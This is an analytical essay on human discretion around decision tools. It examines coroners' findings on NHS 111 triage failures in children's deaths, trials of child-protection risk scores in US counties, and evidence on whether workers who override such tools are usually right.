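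NHS Digital defended not asking every caller about disabilities and medical history. It argued that these questions could delay the check for life-threatening symptoms and that a non-clinical call taker could not safely interpret the answers. However, a call counts as complex if the caller volunteers a medical history or cannot name a main symptom, if medicines are involved, or if the information is unclear.

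Hannah's calls qualified as complex on several grounds, but so would a call from anyone who mentions an old illness or a daily tablet. Clinicians could hardly take all of these calls, so call takers presumably have to decide which ones to treat as complex. This requires a great deal of discretion, though officially they have very little.

Hannah died even though a clinician was consulted. Henderson found the adviser's expertise "wholly inadequate" for the job, because she had no current or relevant experience of emergency department nursing and did not assess Hannah's condition rigorously enough. NHS Digital replied that the ambulance service was responsible for choosing clinicians with suitable skills.

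### Sebastian Hibberd and Myla Deviren

In 2019, three coroners wrote prevention of future deaths reports after the 111 service missed serious abdominal illness in children. News Sniffer's *NHS 111*, an archived copy of a BBC News story, notes that all three were concerned about whether children could understand the questions or describe their symptoms.

Sebastian Hibberd, aged six, died in Plymouth on 12 October 2015 of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. His father first rang 111 that morning. Sebastian was confused and had green vomit, stomach pain, and cold hands and feet. According to ITV News' *More children could die, coroner warns, as he demands NHS 111 changes* (2019), the coroner, Ian Arrow, thought treatment at 8.44 am might well have saved him. The service did not recognise how serious his condition was until 1.54 pm.

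Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths* (2019) lists Arrow's concerns. When the inquest ended, NHS Pathways still had no question about cold hands and feet for children over five; the one added after William's death was for younger children. Its question about green vomit came up only if the child had been in severe pain for more than four hours, so it would not have come up for Sebastian.

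NHS Digital lowered that threshold from severe to moderate pain, as Pulse's *NHS 111 updated protocols after it was blamed for death of six-year-old* reported. NHS Digital denied that the pathways were deficient and described the change as a precaution against "any potential human error". That description doesn't fit Arrow's finding, because a call taker cannot mishandle a question that the software never displays.

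Myla Deviren was two when she died of a twisted bowel in August 2015. Her mother had been advised by an NHS website to take her to an emergency department, but rang 111 at about four in the morning. The call taker did not recognise which of Myla's many symptoms mattered most, but did pass the call to a clinical adviser. When the adviser heard that Myla had blue lips and was breathless, her first instinct was to call an ambulance. Rhodes-Kemp (2019) reports in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths* that she ignored this instinct and took the mother through pathways for less serious symptoms.

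Of these cases, this is the clearest example of someone following a tool instead of a correct judgement, and it looks like automation bias. But the adviser's own judgement was not firm. She could hear Myla's rapid breathing when Myla's mother held the phone close, but did not understand its significance. An out-of-hours nurse then decided early in the next call that Myla had gastroenteritis, and nothing suggests that software led her to that mistake. The nurse later accepted that she should have sent Myla to the GP on duty.

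Rhodes-Kemp proposed a new default for children, which was to call an ambulance if in doubt. This would probably have saved Myla, but it would also be expensive, because about a fifth of calls to 111 and the out-of-hours service concerned sick children, and someone who cannot see the child will very often be in doubt.

### Oscar Keenan: the right output for the wrong answers?

Oscar Keenan was 30 days old when he died of sepsis on 26 June 2024. He had a urinary obstruction that put him at risk of infection, and his preventive antibiotics had not been restarted as planned. His family rang 111 at 5.31 am that day because he was having trouble breathing. The outcome of the 111 assessment was that a GP should ring them within an hour. The GP did so and sent them straight to hospital.

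Leach (2025), in *Oscar Keenan*, concluded that the algorithm did not effectively assess a newborn whose condition was getting worse. She was also concerned that the service relied entirely on the algorithm, and that the algorithm did not seem to direct call takers to a clinician early enough.

She had not heard from the people who ran the call centre. South Central Ambulance Service (2025) wrote that it was disappointed not to have had the chance to take part in the inquest. Its own auditor had listened to the call two days after Oscar died and found that the call taker should have used the software's supporting notes to ask more about Oscar's breathing, and should have asked a clinician if the answers were still unclear. The auditor thought that the parents' description should have led to a Category 2 ambulance, the second most urgent kind.

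NHS England (2025) agreed that the call taker should have sought help, partly because Oscar's breathing was audible on the line. But it maintained that his symptoms did not meet the criteria for a Category 1 or 2 ambulance, and that the algorithm had "functioned as intended" and needed no changes.

These two accounts conflict unless NHS England meant the symptoms as the call taker entered them. If so, the software gave the correct output for inaccurate answers. A developer could fairly say it worked, but a coroner might reasonably expect a tool for people without medical training to help them get accurate answers from frightened parents, since that is most of the job.

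### Theo Tuikubulau: one breathing problem, two categories

Theo Tuikubulau, aged three, died in July 2022 of sepsis caused by an invasive infection with the same type of bacterium that had killed William. In the four days before his death, his mother called 999 and 111 several times. She reported that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. In Devon, the 999 service used the MPDS, which gave Theo a Category 1 response, while the 111 service used NHS Pathways, which gave him a Category 2 response.

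Wiltshire (2026), in *Theo Tuikubulau*, wrote that this appeared to create a "two-tiered system" in Devon and perhaps across the country. She heard evidence at the inquest that MPDS and NHS Pathways were likely to rank breathing problems differently, and NHS England later confirmed one reason to her. If a caller to an MPDS service volunteers that a child has turned blue, the call taker treats the breathing as ineffective. NHS Pathways did not include a question about blueness, so blueness was not a specific trigger for Category 1.

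In March, NHS England (2026) told her that neither system needed to change. It argued that sending a Category 1 ambulance to every patient with any blueness would create too many top-priority calls and so might delay help for the sickest. That risk is real, but NHS England gave no figures for it, and services that use the MPDS already accept some of it. NHS England also argued that both systems would reach Category 1 for a child like Theo, who was fighting for breath and fluctuating in consciousness.

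Wiltshire wrote back in April to ask how the two systems could now agree, when the inquest had heard that both triaged Theo correctly but put him in different categories.

NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), sent in June, focused on consciousness and said that call takers should treat a child under five who is going in and out of consciousness as unconscious. When the providers of both systems ran test calls on that basis, both systems produced Category 1. NHS England said it would advise every 111 and 999 service by the end of June that call takers must have immediate support if they still cannot tell whether a child under five is conscious after using all the available information, including background noise.

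The new advice is useful, but it doesn't remove the difference that worried Wiltshire. Under MPDS, if a caller says at the start of the call that a child is fighting for breath or turning blue, the child gets Category 1 whether conscious or not. Under NHS Pathways, if a conscious toddler is fighting for breath, the choice between Category 1 and Category 2 depends on the answers to further questions (whether it came on quickly and whether the child might be choking). The test calls did not cover a conscious child.

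NHS England's letter was also unclear about who should provide the support. One passage requires clinical support, while another allows support from a call-handling supervisor. The case of Oliver Shelley, 17, shows why this matters. His parents rang 999 on 22 July 2024 because they suspected meningitis, and reported vomiting, reduced consciousness and a rash that did not fade under pressure. According to *Oliver Shelley* (Henderson, 2026), the call taker could not decide which symptom to put first and asked for operational support to find out whether there was a meningitis pathway.

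NHS Pathways had no option for specific diseases because it sorts calls by symptom. NHS England told Henderson in July 2026 that almost any choice would have led to a Category 2 ambulance, including rash, vomiting, headache and behaviour change. But the call taker consulted a senior colleague who was not a clinician, and the call then went into a queue for a clinician. An hour after the call began, the call taker promised the parents a call back within 20 minutes. It came after an hour and 41 minutes. The parents had already driven Oliver to hospital, where he died that night.

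Henderson asked for a dedicated sepsis pathway. NHS England replied that it already repeats sepsis questions across many pathways. The ambulance service now instructs staff to involve a clinician earlier when a patient has multiple or unclear symptoms.

### Four kinds of failure, and what each implies for discretion

The findings fall into four kinds, and most of the calls went wrong in more than one way.

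| | The tool lacked the sign | The answer did not fit the options | The call taker departed from the tool | Help was not sought, or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Mead | Falling temperature | "Limp" but not "floppy" | Too little probing | No clinician consulted |
| Sebastian Hibberd | Cold hands and feet; green vomit without long, severe pain | Pain questions unsuited to a child | Not established | Coroner questioned arrangements for referring unusual cases |
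| Myla Deviren | Not established | Many symptoms at once | Not established | Clinicians consulted, but they misjudged the case |
| Hannah Royle | Disputed | She could not speak | Algorithm not completed correctly | First call not transferred; poor advice on the second |
| Theo Tuikubulau | Blue lips, in NHS Pathways | In and out of consciousness | Disputed | Not established |
| Oscar Keenan | Disputed | Breathing hard to describe | Too little probing | No clinician consulted |
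| Oliver Shelley | Disputed | No single main symptom | Call not compliant | Non-clinician consulted; late call back |

Call takers need a way to act on a sign that the tool lacks, at least to obtain a stronger response. This only helps with signs they can recognise. In an earlier case, South Central Ambulance Service found that the software had not taken account of a breathless patient's grey lips and that the call taker had not known what they meant. It sent a memo to all its call-taking staff. A clinician later confirmed taking over a call that a colleague had passed on because of the patient's lip colour. It is easy to teach call takers about blue or grey lips this way. A falling temperature, which many GPs would miss, is better suited to a new question in the software, because that would reach every call taker who uses it.

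Coroners have also asked for more weight to be given to what parents think. NHS Digital (2022) resisted this after the death of a child called Esma Guzel, arguing that parental concern varies too much from person to person and that physical signs usually identify severe illness better. A parent's feeling that something is seriously wrong counts as one sign that a child cannot carry on as normal. NHS Digital also refused to let call takers decide which earlier doctor's visits were relevant, because it considered such discretion unsafe for non-clinical staff. The policy looks callous in the cases of Oliver and Hannah, where Oliver's parents and Hannah's mother were right about what was wrong, but coroners do not see the many calls from parents who fear meningitis when their child has a cold.

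When an answer doesn't fit the options, the call taker needs freedom to ask more questions more than freedom to change the outcome the software gives. South Central Ambulance Service describes a woman who felt very unwell and had sore breasts eight weeks after giving birth. The software asked about breastfeeding, and the call taker entered "no" because she was expressing milk rather than feeding the baby directly. She was told to see a GP within six hours. One more question would have shown that the answer should be "yes", and she would have been told to speak to a GP within an hour.

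Designers can also choose what a "not sure" answer leads to. In William's pathway, "not sure" about pain counted as "no". When a child is unconscious, "not sure" about normal breathing leads to a Category 1 ambulance. A more cautious response to "not sure" makes the outcome depend less on the call taker's skill, but also sends more ambulances to children who don't need them.

The call takers in these cases departed from the tool mostly by omission. They probed too little, left the algorithm incomplete or failed to bring in a clinician. Such departures are the best argument for binding call takers tightly to the tool and auditing them. But no published account describes a call taker who rejected a disposition because she thought she knew better, so these deaths provide very little evidence about whether letting call takers override the software would help or harm.

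Call takers who fail to seek help already have permission to ask for it, so permission is not enough. Some automatic triggers do not rely on the call taker to notice that she needs help. One is three "not sure" answers. Another, which NHS Digital quoted from the specification for 111 services, is a third call about the same patient in four days. That call must go to a clinician if an ambulance is not necessary. Hannah's parents rang only twice, so this trigger did not apply.

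How well a trigger works depends on whether the clinician is free to take the call, competent to judge it and willing to depart from the pathway. Myla's mother reached a clinician within about 15 minutes, and the clinician's first thought was right.

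## What changes when child protection workers are shown a risk score?

A few American child protection agencies have let researchers test a tool by showing workers the score for some families and not for others, then comparing what happens to the children. This is a better test than inquests and inquiries, which start from children who died and so can't show how often a tool helps.

### A trial with 4,681 children

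*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025, revised February 2026) reports the most informative trial, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports. Somebody read out the caller's account. For randomly chosen families, a team member then looked up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the estimated chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. The team talked until everyone agreed on whether to investigate.

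The model used several hundred facts from past records and nothing from the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of those facts. Nobody had to open the tool or follow it, but teams wrote the score in their notes at least 73 percent of the time when it was available.

A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Children were the subject of 2.2 reports on average during the trial, so randomly reassigning families with each new report would gradually have shown workers the scores for most of the comparison group.

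Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child's first report in the trial. Like the earlier check of Allegheny's score against hospital records, this avoids much of the circularity of judging a score by later removals.

| Type of hospital visit or admission | Per 1,000 children, no score | Change with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
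| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six figures fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level on its own. The p-value for injuries means that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100 if the score made no difference. The standard error implies a range from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise, so the 21 percent in the paper's abstract is a very rough estimate.

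An index combining the six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for those who did not. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not a formula for combining them. When they instead counted the separate hospital visits in any of the six categories, the p-value was 0.100.

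A small number of badly harmed children also strongly influenced the result. About 1.5 percent of children were in the worst 1 percent of the index without the score and 0.6 percent with it, a difference of about 20 children. Every child in the worst 1 percent was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so those 20 could account for nearly half the average improvement, or more. The trial is decent evidence that the score helped, and much better evidence than most agencies have for any of their procedures, but a second, similar trial could plausibly find no benefit.

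### The same number of investigations, but different families

Teams that saw the score did not investigate more families than teams that didn't see it, and they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. The overall investigation rate was about 30 percent. In both groups, a child with a score of 20 was about as likely to get an investigation as a child with a low score.

There are good reasons for this. State law requires an investigation when a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and therefore a low score. A family with a long record may score 19, but the team should not investigate if the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The county had also investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score within the previous year, so visiting them again might have added little.

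The teams didn't follow the score, but Grimon and Mills think it helped by saving the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for what had changed. Several of their results fit this account. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. The teams therefore seem to have become better at choosing which children not to investigate, though this result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Among the children they did investigate, investigators who had no access to the score themselves found injuries about 5 percentage points more often when the team had seen it, up from 6 percent.

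The benefit also came mostly from difficult cases, such as those where the team's notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". The score made almost no difference in straightforward cases.

The evidence from the notes is weaker. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". They may have been thinking harder about how the family's situation had changed, but a team that has just looked at a summary of a family's history will probably use "prior" more often anyway.

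For 11 percent of the children in the score group, workers tried to look up the score but the system failed to show it. Those children fared about the same as the comparison group, which counts against the idea that the effect came mostly from opening the tool and being reminded to consider the family's past. Grimon and Mills still can't rule out that showing any number at all would have had the same effect.

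The paper also examines whether the county should have required an investigation above some score. Among children who scored 20 and whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above it when the team had. This suggests that a compulsory rule would have caught little additional harm once teams could see the score, but the difference is too uncertain to settle the matter (p = 0.070). The abstract claims that workers with the score would do better than the algorithm deciding alone. However, the paper finds no statistically clear difference in harm to children, although its comparison deliberately favours the algorithm.

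The 2026 version corrects two mistakes in earlier drafts. One draft reported a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between groups of children, but a malfunctioning software command had produced that result. Another reported that teams with the score investigated high-scoring children slightly less often. That result disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose teams had never opened the tool.

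### Other agencies, other effects

In Northampton County, supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to the score across 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, more of the children with the highest predicted risk entered foster care and more received services. Little changed for the other children. There were fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards.

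The fall in later reports may mean that fewer children came to harm, but part of it could result from the extra placements alone, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher would have reported. Hospital records would be a better test of whether fewer children were harmed.

A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found an effect at the low end of the scale instead. In a large county in the western United States, a technical limitation meant that the score appeared in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. The study compared the two, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When the score was available, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the others down a less intrusive track. They did not treat higher-risk referrals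 differently. The effects were small and faded over time.

Vaithianathan leads the team that builds these models, so she had no obvious motive to report that the effects faded. The design assumes that nothing other than the score changed the difference between morning and afternoon decisions, which is plausible but less secure than random assignment.

Access to a score led to more intervention among the highest-scoring families in one county, less among the lowest-scoring in another, and a different choice of families in a third. The stage of the decision may explain some of these differences, because the Northampton supervisors were choosing which cases needed closer scrutiny, whereas the teams in the other two studies were screening new reports. It would be unwise to assume that an effect found in one agency will occur in another.

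National data are harder to interpret. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, examined 121 counties in eight states and found that confirmations of maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1 percent after agencies adopted risk models for use during investigations. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national data from 2010 to 2023, also finds fewer confirmations after agencies adopt screening algorithms, with no increase in investigations. It treats the decline as a sign that workers under time pressure defer to the algorithm. But a confirmation is a worker's conclusion, so the totals alone can't show whether fewer children were being harmed, workers had stopped accusing innocent parents, or workers had stopped investigating properly.

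### Allegheny County and racial gaps

Allegheny County introduced its score for all eligible referrals in August 2016, so it had no comparison group like the one in a trial. In 2019 Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, under contract to the county, evaluated the first version for accuracy, workload, racial disparities and consistency by comparing trends before and after the tool was introduced. Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that such methods are less robust than a randomised trial, because anything else that changed in 2016 could affect the result. Grimon and Mills summarise the evaluation as finding that racial disparities in the agency's interventions fell, but that the effects on children's welfare were less clear.

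Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan looked at race in more detail in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026). About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its population is Black. The study's main sample was 79,725 referrals from between 2010 and September 2019 that the county could choose not to investigate.

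Before the tool, the county investigated referrals involving a Black child 11 percentage points more often than those involving only white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. In the raw figures, the investigation rate fell by about 4 points for referrals involving a Black child and by less than 1 point for the others. Among referrals with the same score, the gap narrowed by 3.1 points. Most of the change came from referrals with high scores, for which the default is to investigate. Applying the same default to every referral above a given score presumably leaves less room for treating similar families differently.

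The gap in removals within three months also shrank, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. To check whether a wider effort to reduce disparities was responsible, the researchers compared referrals that the tool covered with those that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate. The score plays no part in decisions to investigate the latter, so a general change in the county's attitudes should have affected them too. The gap in removals narrowed for the covered referrals relative to the others.

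This check is clever, but the other referrals mostly allege physical or sexual abuse, while those the tool covers mostly concern neglect. The opioid crisis, which Rittenhouse and colleagues say mainly affected white communities, could have increased removals of white children for neglect but not for abuse. The researchers adjust for recorded drug and alcohol concerns, which should partly address this problem. Two of the three researchers also helped to build the tool.

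A smaller gap doesn't show that decisions improved, since an agency could narrow it by overlooking endangered Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that two kinds of mistake became less common for both Black and white children: investigating families when no removal followed, and closing reports about children whom the county later removed. This evidence is less reassuring if removals are a poor measure of harm, because both mistakes are defined by whether a child was removed.

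The dispute over race in Allegheny is partly about what to compare the tool with. Logan Stapleton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in 2022 that the tool was not "decreasing the impact among Black families", and that the county's statements about accuracy and disparity were misleading. He and Hao-Fei Cheng were among the researchers who compared the screeners' actual decisions with those the score would have produced alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant the score to work alone, and compare the same decisions with those from before 2016. Both comparisons could be right, because the racial gap could be smaller when workers use the score than when either workers or the score decide alone. Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, admitted to StateScoop that the data have biases, but said the tools help workers decide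 with less bias than "gut alone".

The Colorado trial offers some support for both claims. Ranking children purely by score would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the workers made on their own. But without the score, workers investigated low-scoring Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when they saw the score. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children, so the 60-point figure is not a credible general estimate.

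### What Los Angeles has shown

Route Fifty's *Child abuse risk analysis tool flags families that need enhanced social services* (2022) reports that Los Angeles County gives its score to supervisors because inexperienced social workers often handled emergencies without enough support and had too many cases. The county itself found no increase in racial bias, and the team that developed the model produced the figures on foster care and early closure. Those figures show how the score ranks children and which children it selects, but they don't compare children whose supervisors saw the score with similar children whose supervisors did not.

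### Inside the meetings

Douglas County, also in Colorado, ran its own randomised trial and let researchers film the meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals. Only some of the teams could see the score. The transcripts show what those teams said when they saw it, which averages don't reveal.

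A typical referral took 12 minutes. The team reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them, reached a view, and then opened the tool. If the score matched their view, they moved on. One worker said that a low score after a decision to close "makes sense". The researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's view.

Workers found middling scores of little use. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered foster care, but nobody discussed it. Teams in the other Colorado trial also seem to have discussed only the score. This matters because the scale is easy to misread. In that trial, a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal, but "15 out of 20" might suggest 75 percent.

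When a score surprised them, workers usually explained it away. Some guessed the score before seeing it. One guessed 8, saw that the score was 15, and decided to "stick with 8". Workers suspected the tool of giving too much weight to old events, to alcohol or to the parent who no longer lived with the child. Their doubts were often reasonable, since the model used no information from the new report. But they were sometimes wrong about what data it did use, and several assumed incorrectly that it included parents' criminal records. Training lasted three hours, and some staff admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

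The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, the team had meant to close an ambiguous report of physical abuse, but reconsidered the child's cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, the team had meant to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they messaged the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation. In both cases, the team escalated its response. Many of the teams never saw a score, so two in 207 is not the rate at which scores changed decisions.

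Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and decisions across the referrals, and took this to confirm that scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The lack of association isn't enough to show this, because Grimon and Mills found a relationship almost as weak in their trial, whether or not workers saw the score, and showing the score still seems to have improved the choice of families.

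The timing of the score may explain why the two counties look so different. The Douglas County team saw it after forming a view, so it could only confirm or challenge that view. Workers in the other county saw it before the main discussion, when it could still influence what they talked about. The transcripts also date from soon after the tool was introduced, and workers knew they were on camera.

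The wider trial in Douglas County, reported in *Algorithms and Decision-making* (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2025), is also consistent with modest effects. According to Grimon and Mills, discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but there was too little data to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and families could switch groups when they were reported again.

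### Distrust, workarounds and the cost of disagreeing

Nobody in the Douglas County transcripts openly resisted the tool, but interviews elsewhere suggest that some workers did. In research published in 2022, Cheng and colleagues asked Allegheny workers to look back on their use of the score, and Haim and Vaithianathan cite that research as evidence that frontline staff may deliberately soften an algorithm's recommendations. Interviews are a good way to learn people's reasons, but people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were. The transcripts record what workers said at the time, including the guessing game, which few would have mentioned to an interviewer.

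The rules on whether workers may disagree with a risk score seem to matter at least as much as whether workers trust it. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research by Feely on a risk assessment that gives workers a number without telling them how to combine it with their own judgement. In what she calls the "tight state", some workers manipulated the assessment, while others escalated cases about families they probably would not otherwise have considered at risk. A worker who cannot comfortably disagree with the number can change what goes into it or act on it against her better judgement. When software calculates the score from stored records, workers have little opportunity to change the inputs, so more of them may act on scores they disagree with.

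Supervisors can exert this pressure without meaning to. In one Douglas County meeting, workers worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision to close a report "because of the score", although they had no formal obligation to act on it. Some Allegheny screeners also felt pushed to follow the score. If managers also count how often each person disagrees with the score, a screener may save her disagreements for the cases she is surest about and follow the score in the doubtful ones, where discussion seems to help most. In the trial that found fewer injuries, workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the tool, and most looked at it anyway.

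### Is a score worth having if it seldom changes a decision?

A tool can be useful even if it changes few decisions, because most decisions don't need changing. If a team would have been right about 97 families in 100 without the tool, it can help only with the other three. Its value depends on whether it corrects those three decisions and how many of the good ones it spoils. The Douglas County transcripts don't record what happened to the children afterwards, so they can't be used to measure either.

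A score is also fairly cheap. Grimon and Mills put the cost of theirs at about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. They take $62,500 as a low estimate of what maltreatment costs the public for each child. Their calculation assumes the tool prevented maltreatment for 20 children, the difference in the worst 1 percent of the harm index. That assumption is generous, because they had not registered that result in advance and many of the children had probably suffered maltreatment before the trial. But preventing maltreatment for just five children would cover the first two years.

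The case for showing workers the score is much weaker where they see it last and treat it as a grade on the assessment they have already made. Such an agency could show the score earlier, or only when it is extreme. Allegheny instead hides many of the extreme scores and shows the middling ones, which the Douglas County workers found least helpful.

Agencies should also be careful not to judge a tool only by how closely decisions follow its score. In the larger Colorado trial, that measure was almost the same in both groups, so a manager who relied on it alone might have concluded that staff were ignoring a good tool and made it compulsory.

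## When workers overrule a tool, are they usually right?

The Colorado trials compared teams that saw a score with teams that didn't. But an agency writing rules on overrides needs to know whether the worker or the tool is usually right when the worker rejects the tool's recommendation.

### The broken leg

The classic argument for overruling a formula comes from Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who began the systematic comparison of formulas with experts in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the 90 percent. The formula's designer could hardly have allowed for broken legs, because too few people in the data had one.

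Emergency call takers also encounter "broken-leg" cases, in which a fact the tool doesn't ask about should change the decision. The MPDS ranks calls from Alpha, the lowest level, through Bravo, Charlie and Delta to Echo, and a mild headache is an Alpha call. In *Green vs. Yellow*, a column in the journal of the body that maintains the protocol, Braunschweiger imagines a caller with a mild headache who adds that he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly whenever he gets one. The protocol has no question about that, and the call taker should raise the call to Charlie.

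In both examples the new fact is fairly certain, is almost enough to decide the case by itself, and is missing from the formula. Most reasons for overruling a tool are weaker. A mother who sounds evasive on the phone may be hiding something, or she may be frightened of the agency. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote in the journal *Science* that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula treated too many cases as exceptions, and so changed more correct predictions to wrong ones than the reverse.

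If a formula answers yes or no and is right in 90 of 100 cases, it makes ten mistakes. A worker who overrules it in 20 of the 100 can at best match its accuracy, and only by catching all ten mistakes.

Child protection tools leave more room for exceptions because they are much less accurate than that. But workers can also see exceptions where there are none. The workers in the Douglas County meetings usually explained away surprising scores, sometimes on mistaken assumptions about what data the model used. A fact justifies an override only if the tool has missed it or got it wrong, and a worker who doesn't know what went into the tool can't easily tell whether it has.

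### Raising the priority in London

Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007) used a year of calls to the London Ambulance Service to test whether call takers were right when they overrode the MPDS software. Call takers could raise the priority the software recommended but not lower it, and the software recorded every change. If they could sense that a patient was sicker than the answers suggested, the patients whose priority they raised should have turned out sicker than other patients with the same recommended priority.

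The researchers used two measures of how sick a patient was: whether the patient was in cardiac arrest, and whether the crew "blued in" the patient (drove to hospital with lights and sirens). They compared calls raised from Charlie to Delta with calls left at Charlie, and calls raised from Delta to Echo with calls left at Delta. An odds ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally likely in both groups.

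| Override | Cardiac arrest: odds ratio (95% interval) | Blued in: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie to Delta | 0 (0 to 41.14) | 0.89 (0.34 to 2.33) |
| Delta to Echo | 0 (0 to 70.05) | 1.17 (0 to 7.12) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and no patient whose priority a call taker had raised was in cardiac arrest. Clawson and colleagues concluded that call takers could not accurately tell when a patient needed more than the protocol indicated. They said the result strengthened the case that automated, protocol-based call taking was more accurate and consistent than individual judgement.

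These figures don't rule out a difference, because the intervals are wide and come from very few cases. In the first comparison, the crews probably blued in fewer than ten of the patients whose priority call takers had raised. Those patients' true odds of being blued in could have been anywhere from a third of the other patients' odds to more than double them.

The outcome measures are also a fairly poor fit for the purpose of an override. According to Braunschweiger, a call taker should override only if she believes the crew and vehicle would otherwise be inadequate to assess or care for the patient. A patient may need a more skilled crew at the scene and still travel to hospital without a siren. A faster or better-equipped crew might also treat the patient well enough to make the siren unnecessary, and then a good override would look like a mistake.

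The researchers also had an interest in the answer. Clawson designed the MPDS, and he and several of his co-authors worked for the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which sets its standards. OPB's *Dying on hold* (2022) reports that Clawson also founded Priority Dispatch, the company that owns the software. Priority Dispatch's *Executive Summary* describes the company as the protocol's sole owner worldwide. These ties are a reason to look hard at a conclusion that goes well beyond the numbers, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

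The London study therefore gives no reason to trust call takers' hunches and very little reason to distrust them. It also can't show how well call takers would do if they could lower a priority, which is the more dangerous kind of override. The study has still been influential. Braunschweiger cites it for the software's "proven accuracy", although he thinks agencies should consider allowing overrides within specific guidelines.

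There is better evidence against leaving out the protocol's questions, which is a different sort of departure. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, found that poor adherence to the protocol was one of the main reasons call takers failed to identify cardiac arrests. In one of the studies it covers, call takers recognised arrests later when they pursued the caller's description of the problem before asking about consciousness and breathing. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English 999 calls, also concluded that stricter adherence might help.

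These findings are compatible with allowing overrides. A call taker who asks every question and then raises the priority has all the information the protocol requires, plus whatever worried her, while one who skips the question about breathing lacks some of that information. However, *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review of 18 articles, rated the overall level of evidence on dispatch accuracy as low to very low.

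### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The most useful evidence from child protection comes from a software fault in Allegheny County's risk score. When the county introduced the score in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family as if it had less past contact with the agency than it really had, or none. The county did not fix the fault until February 2019, and the screeners didn't know about it.

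In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether people can tell when a tool is wrong. It would be unethical to introduce such a fault on purpose. The researchers compared the score each screener saw with the score the model would have produced from the correct data. They left out reports the county was legally required to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice about those. This left 11,802 referrals.

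The score shown was usually correct or close to it. But sometimes the error was large enough to add or remove the flag that made investigation the default. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report.

Staff overruled the flag, by not investigating, in 34 percent of all flagged referrals and in 43 percent of those flagged only because of the fault. They could evidently tell wrong flags from right ones to some extent, but they still investigated 57 percent of the wrongly flagged referrals.

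Screeners did much better with scores that were too low. Among referrals with a shown score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. Among referrals that should have carried the flag, they investigated about the same share whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the error had lowered the estimated risk of removal by more than 12 points.

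Screeners may have overruled the software's mistakes without noticing them. They had the caller's account, and they could open the county's data system, which still held the correct records. A screener who read about several earlier referrals and decided to investigate would appear in the study as having corrected the score, even if she had barely looked at it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records was a key reason for the result. If the county had given screeners only the score and the call, to save them time, they would not have seen the records that contradicted the score.

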